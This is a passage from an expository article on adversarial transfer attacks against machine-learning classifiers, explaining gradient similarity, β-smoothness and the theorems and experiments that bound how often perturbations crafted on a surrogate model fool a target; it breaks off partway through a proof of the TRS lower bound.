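# Bounds on adversarial transfer from gradient similarity and model smoothness

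## Transfer attacks, input gradients and smoothness

Adversarial transfer occurs when a small, deliberate change to an input that fools one machine-learning classifier also fools another that was trained separately. It matters in computer security because an attacker can work out the change on their own model and then try it on a system whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Several theorems bound how often the second model goes wrong. The bounds depend mainly on the angle between the two models' input gradients, which are the directions in which each model's loss grows fastest, and on how quickly those gradients change as the input moves.

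### Classifiers, adversarial examples and attackers

A classifier assigns an input $x$, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A neural network gives each label a confidence score, with the scores adding up to one, and returns the label with the highest score. The loss $\ell(x,y)$ measures how badly those scores fit a label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the score for $y$. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.30. With only two labels, the prediction becomes wrong when the loss for the true label rises above about 0.69, because that label's score is then below a half.

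An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first demonstrations on spam filters to 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported transfer between neural networks. A relatively large fraction of the examples made for one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers, different starting weights or an entirely separate training set.

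*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes two logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers, trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. They end up with similar weights, so similar changes to an image fool both. Similar weights can't be the whole explanation for transfer, since the same overview reports it between quite different methods, such as support vector machines and decision trees. It also warns that an attacker who trains a model on their own data relies somewhat on luck.

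In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation $\delta$ on a surrogate model $F$, which they can inspect, and then applies it to the target model $G$, whose gradients they cannot obtain. Some attackers build the surrogate by querying the target and training on its outputs. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), the first formal account of transfer through aligned gradients, Demontis, Melis and colleagues allowed no queries and instead trained their surrogates on a separate sample of the same kind of data.

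An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label to make the model predict any wrong label. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a particular wrong label $y_t$. Targeted transfer is usually harder because the target model has to predict the same wrong label. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers of small colour photographs using an ordinarily trained surrogate. Against one target network, VGG16, the untargeted attack succeeded 71.4% of the time and the targeted attack 32.7%, with the same limit on the size of the change.

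That limit is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and it has to be stated in a particular norm, which defines the size of a perturbation. Changing two pixels by 0.3 and 0.4 is a perturbation of 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary straight-line length), 0.4 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest single change) and 0.7 in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the changes). The gap between norms widens quickly with the number of pixels. On a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 permits an $\ell_2$ length of up to 2.8. The theorems mostly use $\ell_2$, while experimenters often report $\ell_\infty$.

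The theorems concern attackers who make the loss as large as possible within the perturbation budget (or, for a targeted attack, as small as possible). Other attackers look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, the border between two labels. Demontis and colleagues also chose the first kind of attack, because examples that a model mislabels with high confidence are more likely to transfer.

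### Two ways of counting transfer

The joint transfer probability is the chance that both models are right on the clean input and wrong on the perturbed one. For an untargeted attack and true label $y$, it is

$$\Pr\big(F(x)=y,\; G(x)=y,\; F(x+\delta)\neq y,\; G(x+\delta)\neq y\big).$$

For a targeted attack, both models must output $y_t$ on the perturbed input. *TRS* (2021), which shares its name with a method for training ensembles, uses this definition in its theorems, and Zhang and colleagues adopted it. The conditional transfer rate is a narrower measure. It is the share of perturbations fooling the surrogate that also fool the target.

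The two can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, two attacks use the same thousand images and the same pair of models. All counts below the second row include only images that both models label correctly before the attack.

| | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both models right on the clean image | 900 | 900 |
| Perturbation fools the surrogate | 800 | 300 |
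| Perturbation fools both models | 400 | 240 |
| Joint transfer probability | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 240 / 1,000 = 24% |
| Conditional transfer rate | 400 / 800 = 50% | 240 / 300 = 80% |

Switching from the strong attack to the weak one lowers the joint probability from 40% to 24% but raises the conditional rate from 50% to 80%. This could plausibly happen if the weak attack works only on images close to the decision boundaries of both models. "Higher transferability" in a paper may therefore refer to either measure, and a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other.

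The joint probability cannot exceed the attack's success rate on the surrogate or the accuracy of either model, so the theorems contain terms unrelated to gradients. *TRS* calls an attack $(\alpha,F)$-effective if it succeeds against $F$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A model's risk is its error rate on clean data, and *TRS* uses "empirical risk" to mean its expected loss on clean data.

### Input gradients on a two-pixel image

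An attacker holds the model's weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input, rather than with respect to the weights as in training. The result, $\nabla_x \ell(x,y)$, is the input gradient. It has one component per pixel and points in the direction in which the loss rises most steeply.

Take an image of two pixels with brightnesses $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1, and suppose that the surrogate's loss for the true label is

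$$\ell_F(p,q) = 0.5p^2 + 0.2p + 1.2q - q^2 .$$

At the clean image $(0.4, 0.2)$ the loss is 0.36, so the true label's score is about 70%. The input gradient is $(p+0.2,\; 1.2-2q)$, which at this image equals $(0.6, 0.8)$ and has length 1. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 who moves along the gradient adds $(0.3, 0.4)$ and arrives at $(0.7, 0.6)$. The loss there is 0.745 and the true label's score is about 47%, so the prediction flips if there are only two labels.

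Whether the same step hurts the target depends partly on where the target's gradient points. Gradient similarity $S$ is the cosine of the angle between the two input gradients:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F\|_2\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|_2}.$$

If the target's gradient at the clean image is $(0, 2)$, the dot product is 1.6, the gradients' lengths are 1 and 2, and $S$ is 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. A target gradient of $(0.8, -0.6)$ would be orthogonal to the surrogate's, giving $S = 0$. If $S$ were $-1$, the direction that raises one loss fastest would lower the other fastest. The cosine ignores length, so a target with a tiny gradient can have the same $S$ as one with a huge gradient.

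$S$ is defined for a single input, so a statement about two models has to combine its values over many inputs. If three images give 0.8, 0.3 and $-0.2$, the maximum is 0.8, the average is 0.3 and the minimum is $-0.2$. *TRS* uses the minimum in its lower bound and the maximum in its upper bound, and takes both over every possible input and label, including images no camera would produce. Zhang and colleagues restrict the minimum to the data distribution and measure the average in their experiments.

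*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also takes a mean cosine over test inputs, but points out that the cosine treats all pixels as active contributors, even though models trained to resist attacks have gradients close to zero at many of them.

### The gradient bound and β-smoothness

The gradient bound $B$ is the maximum length of the input gradient over all inputs. In the example, the gradient is longest at $p=1$, $q=0$, where it equals $(1.2, 1.2)$, so $B$ is about 1.70. The loss changes by at most $B$ times the distance the input moves, which makes it a Lipschitz function. *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* (2026) states this property for training losses. The attacker's step of 0.5 could therefore have raised the loss by at most 0.85, and it raised the loss by 0.385.

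β-smoothness limits the change in the gradient itself. A loss is β-smooth if, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and any label,

$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x_1,y) - \nabla_x \ell(x_2,y)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2 .$$

A smaller β means a smoother model, and β = 0 means the loss is linear in the input. A loss with a kink, where the gradient jumps, has no finite β.

β is easy to confuse with $B$. A steep linear loss has a large $B$ and a β of zero, while a loss with tiny, rapid ripples can have a small $B$ and a very large β. Demontis and colleagues describe classifiers with small input gradients as "smoother", which refers to $B$ rather than β. Flatness is a third property, defined by how little the loss changes in a neighbourhood of the adversarial example.

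For a loss with second derivatives, the Hessian gives β a concrete form. This is the square matrix of all second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. In the two-pixel example the Hessian is the same everywhere:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss bends upward along $p$ with curvature 1 and downward along $q$ with curvature 2. Moving $q$ by 0.1 changes the gradient by 0.2, so β must be at least 2, and 2 is enough. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) proves the general result that a function is β-smooth if the spectral norm of its Hessian never exceeds β. For a symmetric matrix such as the Hessian, the spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so downward curvature counts as much as upward.

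Nobody can check the Hessian of a large network at every possible input, so Zhang and colleagues measure local curvature, which is the dominant eigenvalue of the Hessian at a data point, and average it over a sample. The largest local curvature over the data is at most β but can be far smaller. Even where curvature is low at the clean image, the loss may still curve sharply a short distance away.

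### The second-order Taylor inequality

An attacker who knows only the gradient at the clean image can predict the loss after a step $\delta$ by pretending that the loss is linear. β-smoothness caps the error of that prediction:

$$\big|\,\ell(x+\delta,y) - \ell(x,y) - \nabla_x\ell(x,y)\cdot\delta\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives a short proof that does not require convexity. The true change in the loss is the integral of $\nabla_x\ell(x+t\delta,y)\cdot\delta$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting the linear prediction $\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\cdot\delta$ leaves the integral of $\left(\nabla_x\ell(x+t\delta,y)-\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\right)\cdot\delta$. By β-smoothness, the difference between the two gradients has length at most $\beta t\|\delta\|_2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the integrand is at most $\beta t\|\delta\|_2^2$.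 Integrating over $t$ gives the bound $\frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$.

*TRS* derives the same inequality using the Hessian. Its formula for the remainder has a shortened step where the full step should be, but the resulting bound is correct.

In the two-pixel example, the linear prediction for the step $(0.3, 0.4)$ is $0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86$. The true loss is 0.745, so the gap is 0.115, within the inequality's bound of $\tfrac{2}{2}\times 0.25 = 0.25$. The step $(0, 0.5)$ reaches the bound, with a prediction of 0.76 and a true loss of 0.51. Replacing β with the largest signed eigenvalue, 1, would give a bound of 0.125, which is too small for this second step.

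Because the allowance grows with the square of the step length, the inequality is tight for tiny steps and loose for long ones. On the 784-pixel digit with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the allowance can reach $3.92\beta$. It stays below 0.69, the loss at which a two-label prediction flips, only if $\beta$ is under about 0.18.

### The question and the disputes

*TRS* proved lower and upper bounds on the joint transfer probability, given the budget, the accuracy of both models, the attack's success on the surrogate, and the values of $S$, $B$ and β. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) uses the same quantities to study defences against transfer attacks.

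The most basic dispute is over whether the bounds are tight. A bound can be true but vacuous, for example if it only guarantees that a probability is at least zero or at most one, and it is not obvious that real networks have a small enough β to avoid this.

Researchers also disagree about whether smoothness reduces or increases transfer. *TRS* recommends smoother models to reduce transfer between them, while Zhang and colleagues recommend smoother surrogates to increase it.

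The remaining dispute is about how to defend against transfer attacks. An ensemble combines the outputs of several base models, and its designers want a perturbation that fools one of them not to fool the others. *TRS* argues that making the base models' gradients orthogonal isn't enough to achieve this, because two decision boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together even when the gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that puts different filters in front of one model so that their gradients diverge, assumes that the model and filters are smooth and the gradients are bounded.

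## Transfer as a first-order effect of aligned gradients

The theorems on transfer extend an older, simpler explanation: an attack transfers because a small step that raises one model's loss also raises the other's. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave an early version, proposing that neural networks trained in the usual way all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data and so share its weaknesses. It tested this by applying adversarial examples made on a deep network to two shallow ones. Linear behaviour could explain a significant share of the mistakes that carried over, but not all of them.

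Demontis and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula that requires the models to be linear only over the length of the attacker's step.

### Relative damage under an ℓ2 budget

Write $g_F$ and $g_G$ for the input gradients of the surrogate and the target at the clean image. If the surrogate's loss is linear over the step, a perturbation $\delta$ raises it by $g_F\cdot\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$ can raise it by more than $\varepsilon\|g_F\|_2$, and the step along the gradient achieves exactly that:

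$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_F}{\|g_F\|_2}.$$

If the target's loss is linear over the same step, it rises by

$$\Delta\ell_G \approx g_G\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_F\cdot g_G}{\|g_F\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g_G\|_2\,S .$$

An attacker who could inspect the target would move along $g_G$ instead and raise the target's loss by $\varepsilon\|g_G\|_2$. The cosine $S$ is the ratio of the black-box increase in loss to this white-box increase, and the length of the surrogate's gradient has no effect.

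In the two-pixel example, the surrogate's gradient was $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the target's was $(0, 2)$, with $S = 0.8$. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker adds $(0.06, 0.08)$, and the target's loss rises by about 0.16. A white-box attacker would add $(0, 0.1)$ and raise the loss by 0.20. A target with gradient $(0, 0.2)$ has the same cosine, but its loss rises by only 0.016. If the target's gradient were $(-0.6, -0.8)$, the attack would lower its loss by 0.1.

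### The same attack under an ℓ∞ budget

An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every pixel move by $\varepsilon$ independently. The best step on a linear loss moves each pixel by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, so $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_F)$ and

$$\Delta\ell_G \approx \varepsilon\;\mathrm{sign}(g_F)\cdot g_G .$$

The white-box rise is $\varepsilon\|g_G\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient components. The attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so the cosine between the two gradients no longer determines the result.

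Suppose the surrogate's gradient is $(2, 2, 1)$, and compare two targets with gradients $(2, -1, 2)$ and $(1, 2, -2)$. Both target gradients have length 3 and a cosine of 4/9 with the surrogate's, and a white-box $\ell_\infty$ attack would raise either target's loss by $5\varepsilon$. The transferred attack adds $\varepsilon$ to every coordinate, which raises the first target's loss by $3\varepsilon$ (60% of the white-box increase) and the second's by only $\varepsilon$ (20%). A transferred attack can even lower the target's loss when the cosine is positive. This happens with a surrogate gradient of $(10, 1, 1)$ and a target gradient of $(1, -1, -1)$, where the cosine is about 0.46 and the loss falls by $\varepsilon$.

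Demontis and colleagues remark that the alignment measure "slightly changes" for other norms. The examples suggest that this understates the difference, which matters because many experimenters report cosines alongside the success rates of $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The difference is even larger under an $\ell_1$ constraint, because the best linear step changes only the pixel where the surrogate's gradient is largest.

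### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues propose three measures. (They use the letter $S$ for the first of them; here it remains the cosine.)

The size of the target's input gradients limits how much damage an attack can do. This size depends heavily on regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, for example by keeping the weights small (weight decay). Stronger regularisation gives smaller gradients. Gradient size is only useful for comparing the vulnerability of models trained with the same learning algorithm. In the digit experiments, weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable model.

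Alignment is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients, averaged over test images. It allows comparisons between different kinds of surrogate and is quick to compute because it doesn't require running an attack. But a real attacker can't compute it without the target's gradients.

The variability of the surrogate's loss is the variance of that loss at the attack point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples of data. This measure doesn't come from the linear formula. The argument for it is that a complex model's loss has many local peaks that depend on the training sample. If an attack moves the input to one of these peaks, the target's loss may have no peak there.

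### Experiments on digits, apps and faces

The main test used handwritten 8s and 9s. Demontis and colleagues trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, then attacked 1,000 test images with $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 5. The models were support vector machines (SVMs) with linear or curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small neural networks, each with weak and with strong regularisation. They measured transfer by the target's error rate on the perturbed images. This rate includes images that the target mislabels anyway and perturbations that don't fool the surrogate, so it differs from both the joint transfer probability and the conditional transfer rate.

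For linear SVMs at a budget of 1, the last column below should roughly match the cosine if the formula is right.

| Surrogate's regularisation | Target's regularisation | Cosine | Error, transfer attack | Error, white-box attack | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.14 | 9% | 96% | 0.09 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.32 | 28% | 96% | 0.29 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.35 | 5% | 19% | 0.26 |
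| Strong | Strong | 0.88 | 14% | 19% | 0.74 |

The match is good. The remaining gaps probably arise because the ratio compares error rates instead of loss increases, and because pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. Curvature can't explain the gaps, because these models are linear and the attack maximised the raw score for the wrong label, which is also linear.

The table also shows that alignment and gradient size affect transfer separately. The two strongly regularised SVMs are by far the best aligned, but the transferred attack causes only 14% error because even a white-box attack causes only 19%. Averaged across all targets at a budget of 2, attacks from the strongly regularised linear SVM caused 69% error, compared with 22% from the weakly regularised one. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise attackers to use strongly regularised surrogates, and later researchers have tested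 this advice on deeper networks.

A second test used Android apps, where the attacker disguised malware by adding up to 30 features under an $\ell_1$ budget. The study also covered poisoning, in which the attacker plants altered examples in the training data. The same derivation applies to poisoning if one takes the gradient of the loss on validation data with respect to the planted example. The table gives Pearson correlations across surrogate–target pairs.

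| Attack | Cosine and similarity of the two perturbations | Cosine and ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Altered Android apps | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Poisoning, digits | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Poisoning, faces | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The first column compares the perturbation computed on the surrogate with the one computed on the target. The 0.99 there is unsurprising, because when each perturbation follows its own model's gradient, similar gradients give similar perturbations almost by definition. The second column is a better test of the formula, which does well on digits and less well on apps, where the $\ell_1$ budget makes the link with the cosine inexact. The formula explains little for poisoning.

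### Alignment between large image models

Results from larger networks are harder to explain this way. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared the gradients of several networks trained on ImageNet. The cosine similarities between different models' gradients were all close to zero, yet untargeted attacks transferred between the models. Demontis and colleagues cite this paper as having observed gradient alignment, but it found almost none.

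The first-order account can hold even when the gradient cosine is near zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 components, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 would be far above chance. If a white-box attack could raise the target's loss by thirty times the amount needed to flip its label, 5% of that increase would be enough. But this explanation requires the small cosines to be reliably positive, and describing them as "close to zero" doesn't establish that.

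*The Scissors Effect* (2026) tests whether alignment and transfer change together when the attacker uses input diversity, which means randomly resizing the image before computing each gradient. The experiment used 500 ImageNet images and eight surrogate–target pairs, and measured how well the signs of the two gradients agreed at each of ten attack steps. In each pair, when resizing was added, average alignment, the target's loss and the attack's success rate either all rose or all fell. The link was weak for individual images, where the correlation between alignment and whether resizing changed the outcome was about 0.22, which corresponds to roughly 5% of the variation. Alignment is therefore much better at predicting which attack works on average than which images it will work on.

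### Classifiers that must share an adversarial direction

None of these measurements explains why separately trained models should be aligned. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that certain simple classifiers must share adversarial directions. They call $v$ an adversarial direction for a classifier at $x$ if the classifier labels $x$ correctly but changes its label when $x$ is moved far enough along $v$, with no limit on the distance.

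A linear classifier labels $x$ as $+1$ or $-1$ by the sign of $w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ has length 1. If it labels the whole training set correctly, its margin $\gamma$ is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point. One such classifier has the largest possible margin, $\gamma^*$. Its weight vector $w^*$ is a combination of the training points, $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, with $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. For any other linear classifier that gets the training set right,

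$$w\cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b) \;\ge\; \gamma\sum_i\alpha_i > 0 .$$

Adding $b$ changes nothing because the $\alpha_i y_i$ sum to zero, and the inequality holds because every training point lies at least $\gamma$ from the boundary on the correct side. So moving a positive example far enough along $-w^*$, or a negative one far enough along $w^*$, makes every such classifier misclassify it.

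The $\alpha_i$ are non-zero only at points exactly $\gamma^*$ from the maximum-margin boundary, so substituting $w^*$ for $w$ gives $1 = \gamma^*\sum_i\alpha_i$. The cosine between $w$ and $w^*$ is therefore at least $\gamma/\gamma^*$. A linear classifier's input gradient is a multiple of its weight vector, so this is also a lower bound on gradient similarity with the maximum-margin classifier.

Two ordinary classifiers may still be poorly aligned. If both have 90% of the maximum margin, each lies within 26 degrees of $w^*$, and the cosine between them is at least 0.62. If both have only 70%, they could be orthogonal. Charles and colleagues show a pair of linear classifiers for which following either one's gradient never fools the other. The theorem guarantees that a shared direction exists, but an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient may not find it.

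The distance can also be impractically large. No single step length works for every separating classifier and every training point, contrary to a remark by Charles and colleagues. With positive examples at $(0,1)$ and $(5,2)$ and a negative one at $(0,-1)$, $w^* = (0,1)$. A classifier whose boundary passes through the origin one degree from vertical can label all three correctly, but the point $(5,2)$ has to move about 288 units along $-w^*$ before its label changes.

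Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on independent samples of $n$ points. They assume that each classifier is confidently right on a share $1-\rho$ of its own sample, that its weights have length at most $W$ and that inputs have length at most $R$. With probability at least $1-4/n^2$, one direction then works against both classifiers on at least

$$(1-2\rho)\,n - 2WR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n\ln n}$$

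points of each sample. With $\rho = 0.05$ and $WR = 10$, this guarantees about 5,800 points out of 10,000, but for samples of 1,000 the expression is negative and the guarantee is vacuous.

They also analyze two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. If the final layer's weights are all non-negative, the inputs labelled $-1$ form a convex region. For any training point inside this region and any positive training point outside it, some flat boundary of the region separates the two. Moving in the direction from the first point to the second eventually crosses that boundary from anywhere in the region. The same direction therefore fools every network of this type that labels both points correctly.

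It also works against linear classifiers, but the maximum-margin direction may not work against the networks. For positive points at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and a negative one at $(0,-1)$, that direction is straight up. A two-unit network can classify these points by computing $|p|$, the absolute value of the first coordinate, and returning $+1$ when it is at least 0.5. Moving the negative point up any distance does not change the network's output. In experiments on handwritten digits with 50 networks and 50 linear SVMs, perturbations from the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did, while perturbations from networks transferred well to other networks.

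Other shared directions come from the data alone. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives conditions under which shifting an input by the difference between two classes' average images fools several simple types of model. It also constructs a variant of the digit data on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models, so good accuracy on the same task doesn't guarantee transfer.

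### Inferring matching gradients from observed transfer

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reverse the argument in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, using how well attacks transfer to infer how closely the models' gradients match.

Their first measure, $\alpha_1$, is the damage that a transferred attack does to the target divided by the damage of a white-box attack of the same size. Damage here means any change in the model's outputs, whether or not it makes the true label less likely. For a model with one output and a very small step, $\alpha_1$ is the absolute value of the cosine. At a single image, the closest match to the target's gradient that one can get by rescaling the surrogate's is then

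$$\min_a \|g_G - a\,g_F\|_2 = \|g_G\|_2\sqrt{1-\alpha_1^2}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.8$, 60% of the gradient's length is unmatched. The scaling factor $a$ can be negative, so two models with opposite gradients count as a perfect match even though an attack on one would help the other.

The general theorem has the same form but covers many outputs and images. It replaces each gradient with a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and uses one affine map (a linear map plus a constant) to convert the surrogate's outputs into the target's. Because the same map has to work for all images, the theorem also includes a directional measure, $\alpha_2$, which is high when the two models' output changes rotate together from image to image.

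The theorem is an exact equality, but it requires more than the usual attack, which finds only the input direction to which the outputs are most sensitive. Suppose that the surrogate's two outputs have gradients $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$ and the target's have $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$. The strongest attack is the same for both models and transfers perfectly, giving $\alpha_1 = 1$. But no affine map of the surrogate's outputs can recover the target's second gradient, and about 55% of the target Jacobian's size remains unmatched. The full theorem therefore includes an attack along every independent direction.

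Liang and colleagues mainly wanted to predict which pretrained model would adapt best to a new task. They took five networks trained on one set of small photographs, adapted them to another set and compared the resulting accuracy with $\alpha_1$. The two most accurate networks (77% and 78%) also had the highest $\alpha_1$ (0.54 and 0.61), but among the other three, the network with the highest $\alpha_1$ had the lowest accuracy, 28%. The correlation between $\alpha_1$ and the loss after adaptation was $-0.51$ across the five networks. In a similar test on text classifiers, the correlation between $\alpha_1$ and the adapted model's confidence was 0.27. These correlations are modest, and the experiments tested adaptation to new tasks rather than gradient matching itself.

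### What the linear approximation leaves out

All these first-order formulas ignore how the target's gradient changes during the step. If the target's loss is β-smooth, the second-order Taylor inequality gives

$$\Delta\ell_G \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\|g_G\|_2\,S - \frac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2 .$$

This guarantees a rise only when $\varepsilon$ is below $2\|g_G\|_2 S/\beta$. For a gradient of length 2 and $\beta = 2$, the limit is 1.6 if the cosine is 0.8 but only 0.1 if the cosine is 0.05. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which studies attacks on commercial models that process images and text, assumes a Lipschitz gradient and restricts the step size to address this. Its guarantee covers a single gradient step, whereas real attacks take many.

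Cross-entropy can curve sharply even when the classifier is linear. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the true label a probability of 99.3%, or a raw score of 5. A transferred step that lowers the raw score by 6 flips the label and raises the loss by about 1.31. The linear estimate of that rise is only 0.04, because the loss is almost flat where the model is confident. Demontis and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the raw score.

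Labels add another non-linearity. When the budget rises from 1 to 5, the ratio of transferred to white-box error for the two weakly regularised SVMs rises from 0.09 to 0.83, although their gradient cosine is still 0.14. At a budget of 5, the white-box attack already makes the target misclassify every image, so the transferred attack's error can approach the white-box error without any improvement in alignment.

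The formula also doesn't explain some transfer. In a few of the poisoning experiments, the surrogate's attack did more damage than the white-box attack, which under the formula would require a cosine above 1. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate helps the attacker avoid poor local peaks in the target's loss. They also found that attacks with a budget of 1 caused error rates of 42–54% in random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have no useful input gradient. One tree identified an 8 by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Transfer doesn't require aligned gradients even between differentiable models, because two models with almost identical losses can have opposed gradients if their losses contain tiny ripples that are out of phase.

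## Upper and lower bounds from gradient similarity and smoothness

The following surrogate and target losses contain tiny ripples that are out of phase:

$$\ell_F = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2), \qquad \ell_G = x_1 - 0.01\sin(1000x_2).$$

These never differ by more than 0.02. At $x_2=0$ the gradients are $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$, so their cosine is $-0.98$, and the average cosine over all values of $x_2$ is $-0.80$. A step of 0.1 along $x_1$ still raises both losses by 0.1, although someone who measured only the cosine would expect attacks on one model to fail against the other.

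An attacker who takes a single step along the surrogate's gradient could miss this, because that gradient points almost entirely along $x_2$. A step of 0.1 along it from the origin raises the surrogate's loss by only 0.001. An attacker who searches for the highest loss within the same budget moves along $x_1$ and shifts $x_2$ by about 0.0016 to reach the top of a ripple, which raises the surrogate's loss by 0.110 and the target's by 0.090.

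The example requires extreme curvature. The second derivative of the ripple reaches $0.01\times1000^2 = 10{,}000$, so β is 10,000 for both models. Ripples a tenth as high would make the gap between the losses a tenth as large, but keeping the same slopes would require ten times the curvature.

If two models are smooth, their gradients can't differ much at an input without the difference between their losses changing nearby. Suppose the two gradients differ by a vector of length $d$ at some input. The difference between the losses is $2\beta$-smooth, so moving a distance $t$ along its gradient changes it by at least $dt - \beta t^2$. At $t = d/(2\beta)$, the change is at least $d^2/(4\beta)$. In the ripple example, where $d$ is 20, this bound is only 0.01. With the same $d$ and a $\beta$ of 10, the difference between the losses would have to change by at least 10 within a distance of 1.

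*TRS* therefore combines the cosine with β. It proves a lower and an upper bound on the joint transfer probability for untargeted attacks, and another pair for targeted ones. (A separate result replaces gradients with the distance between the distributions of clean and perturbed inputs.)

### The lower bound for untargeted attacks

Write $x' = x+\delta$ for the perturbed image. The theorem assumes that both losses are β-smooth, that each model outputs the label with the smallest loss, that $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, and that the attack fools the surrogate with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The joint transfer probability is then at least

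$$(1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_G} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}} .$$

Here $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the two models' error rates on clean data, and $S_{\min}$ is the smallest cosine between their gradients over every possible input and label. The other two constants measure how hard each model is to fool:

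$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_F(x',y') - \ell_F(x,y) - \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|_2},$$

$$c_G = \max_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_G(x',y') - \ell_G(x,y) + \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

The outer minimum and maximum run over all images and true labels that the data distribution can produce.

A model mislabels $x'$ once its loss for the true label exceeds its smallest loss for any other label. If we ignore the β term for now, the numerator is the rise in the true label's loss that this requires. Dividing by the gradient's length converts that rise into a distance, so the fraction is how far the perturbation must move in the gradient's direction to change the label.

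The β term allows for curvature. It has opposite signs in the two constants because the proof uses $c_F$ in a necessary condition and $c_G$ in a sufficient one. An attack that fools the surrogate must move at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient, and any attack that moves more than $c_G$ along the target's gradient fools the target.

The two-pixel surrogate from earlier shows how much the allowance matters. Its clean loss was 0.36, its gradient had length 1 and β was 2. The step $(0.3, 0.4)$ raised the true label's loss to 0.745, so if there are only two labels, the other label's loss is 0.644. The required climb before the allowance is $0.644-0.36 = 0.284$. The allowance is $\tfrac{2}{2}\times0.25 = 0.25$. It is subtracted for a surrogate, which gives 0.034, and added for a target with the same loss, which gives 0.534. The target's value exceeds the budget of 0.5, so $\varepsilon -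 c_G$ is negative. The proof requires it to be positive, although the statement in *TRS* omits this condition. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this target, even though the step does flip its label.

### Proof of the lower bound

The proof starts by listing everything that can go wrong. An attack transfers unless the surrogate mislabels the clean image, the target mislabels it, the attack fails on the surrogate or the attack fails on the target. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their chances, so

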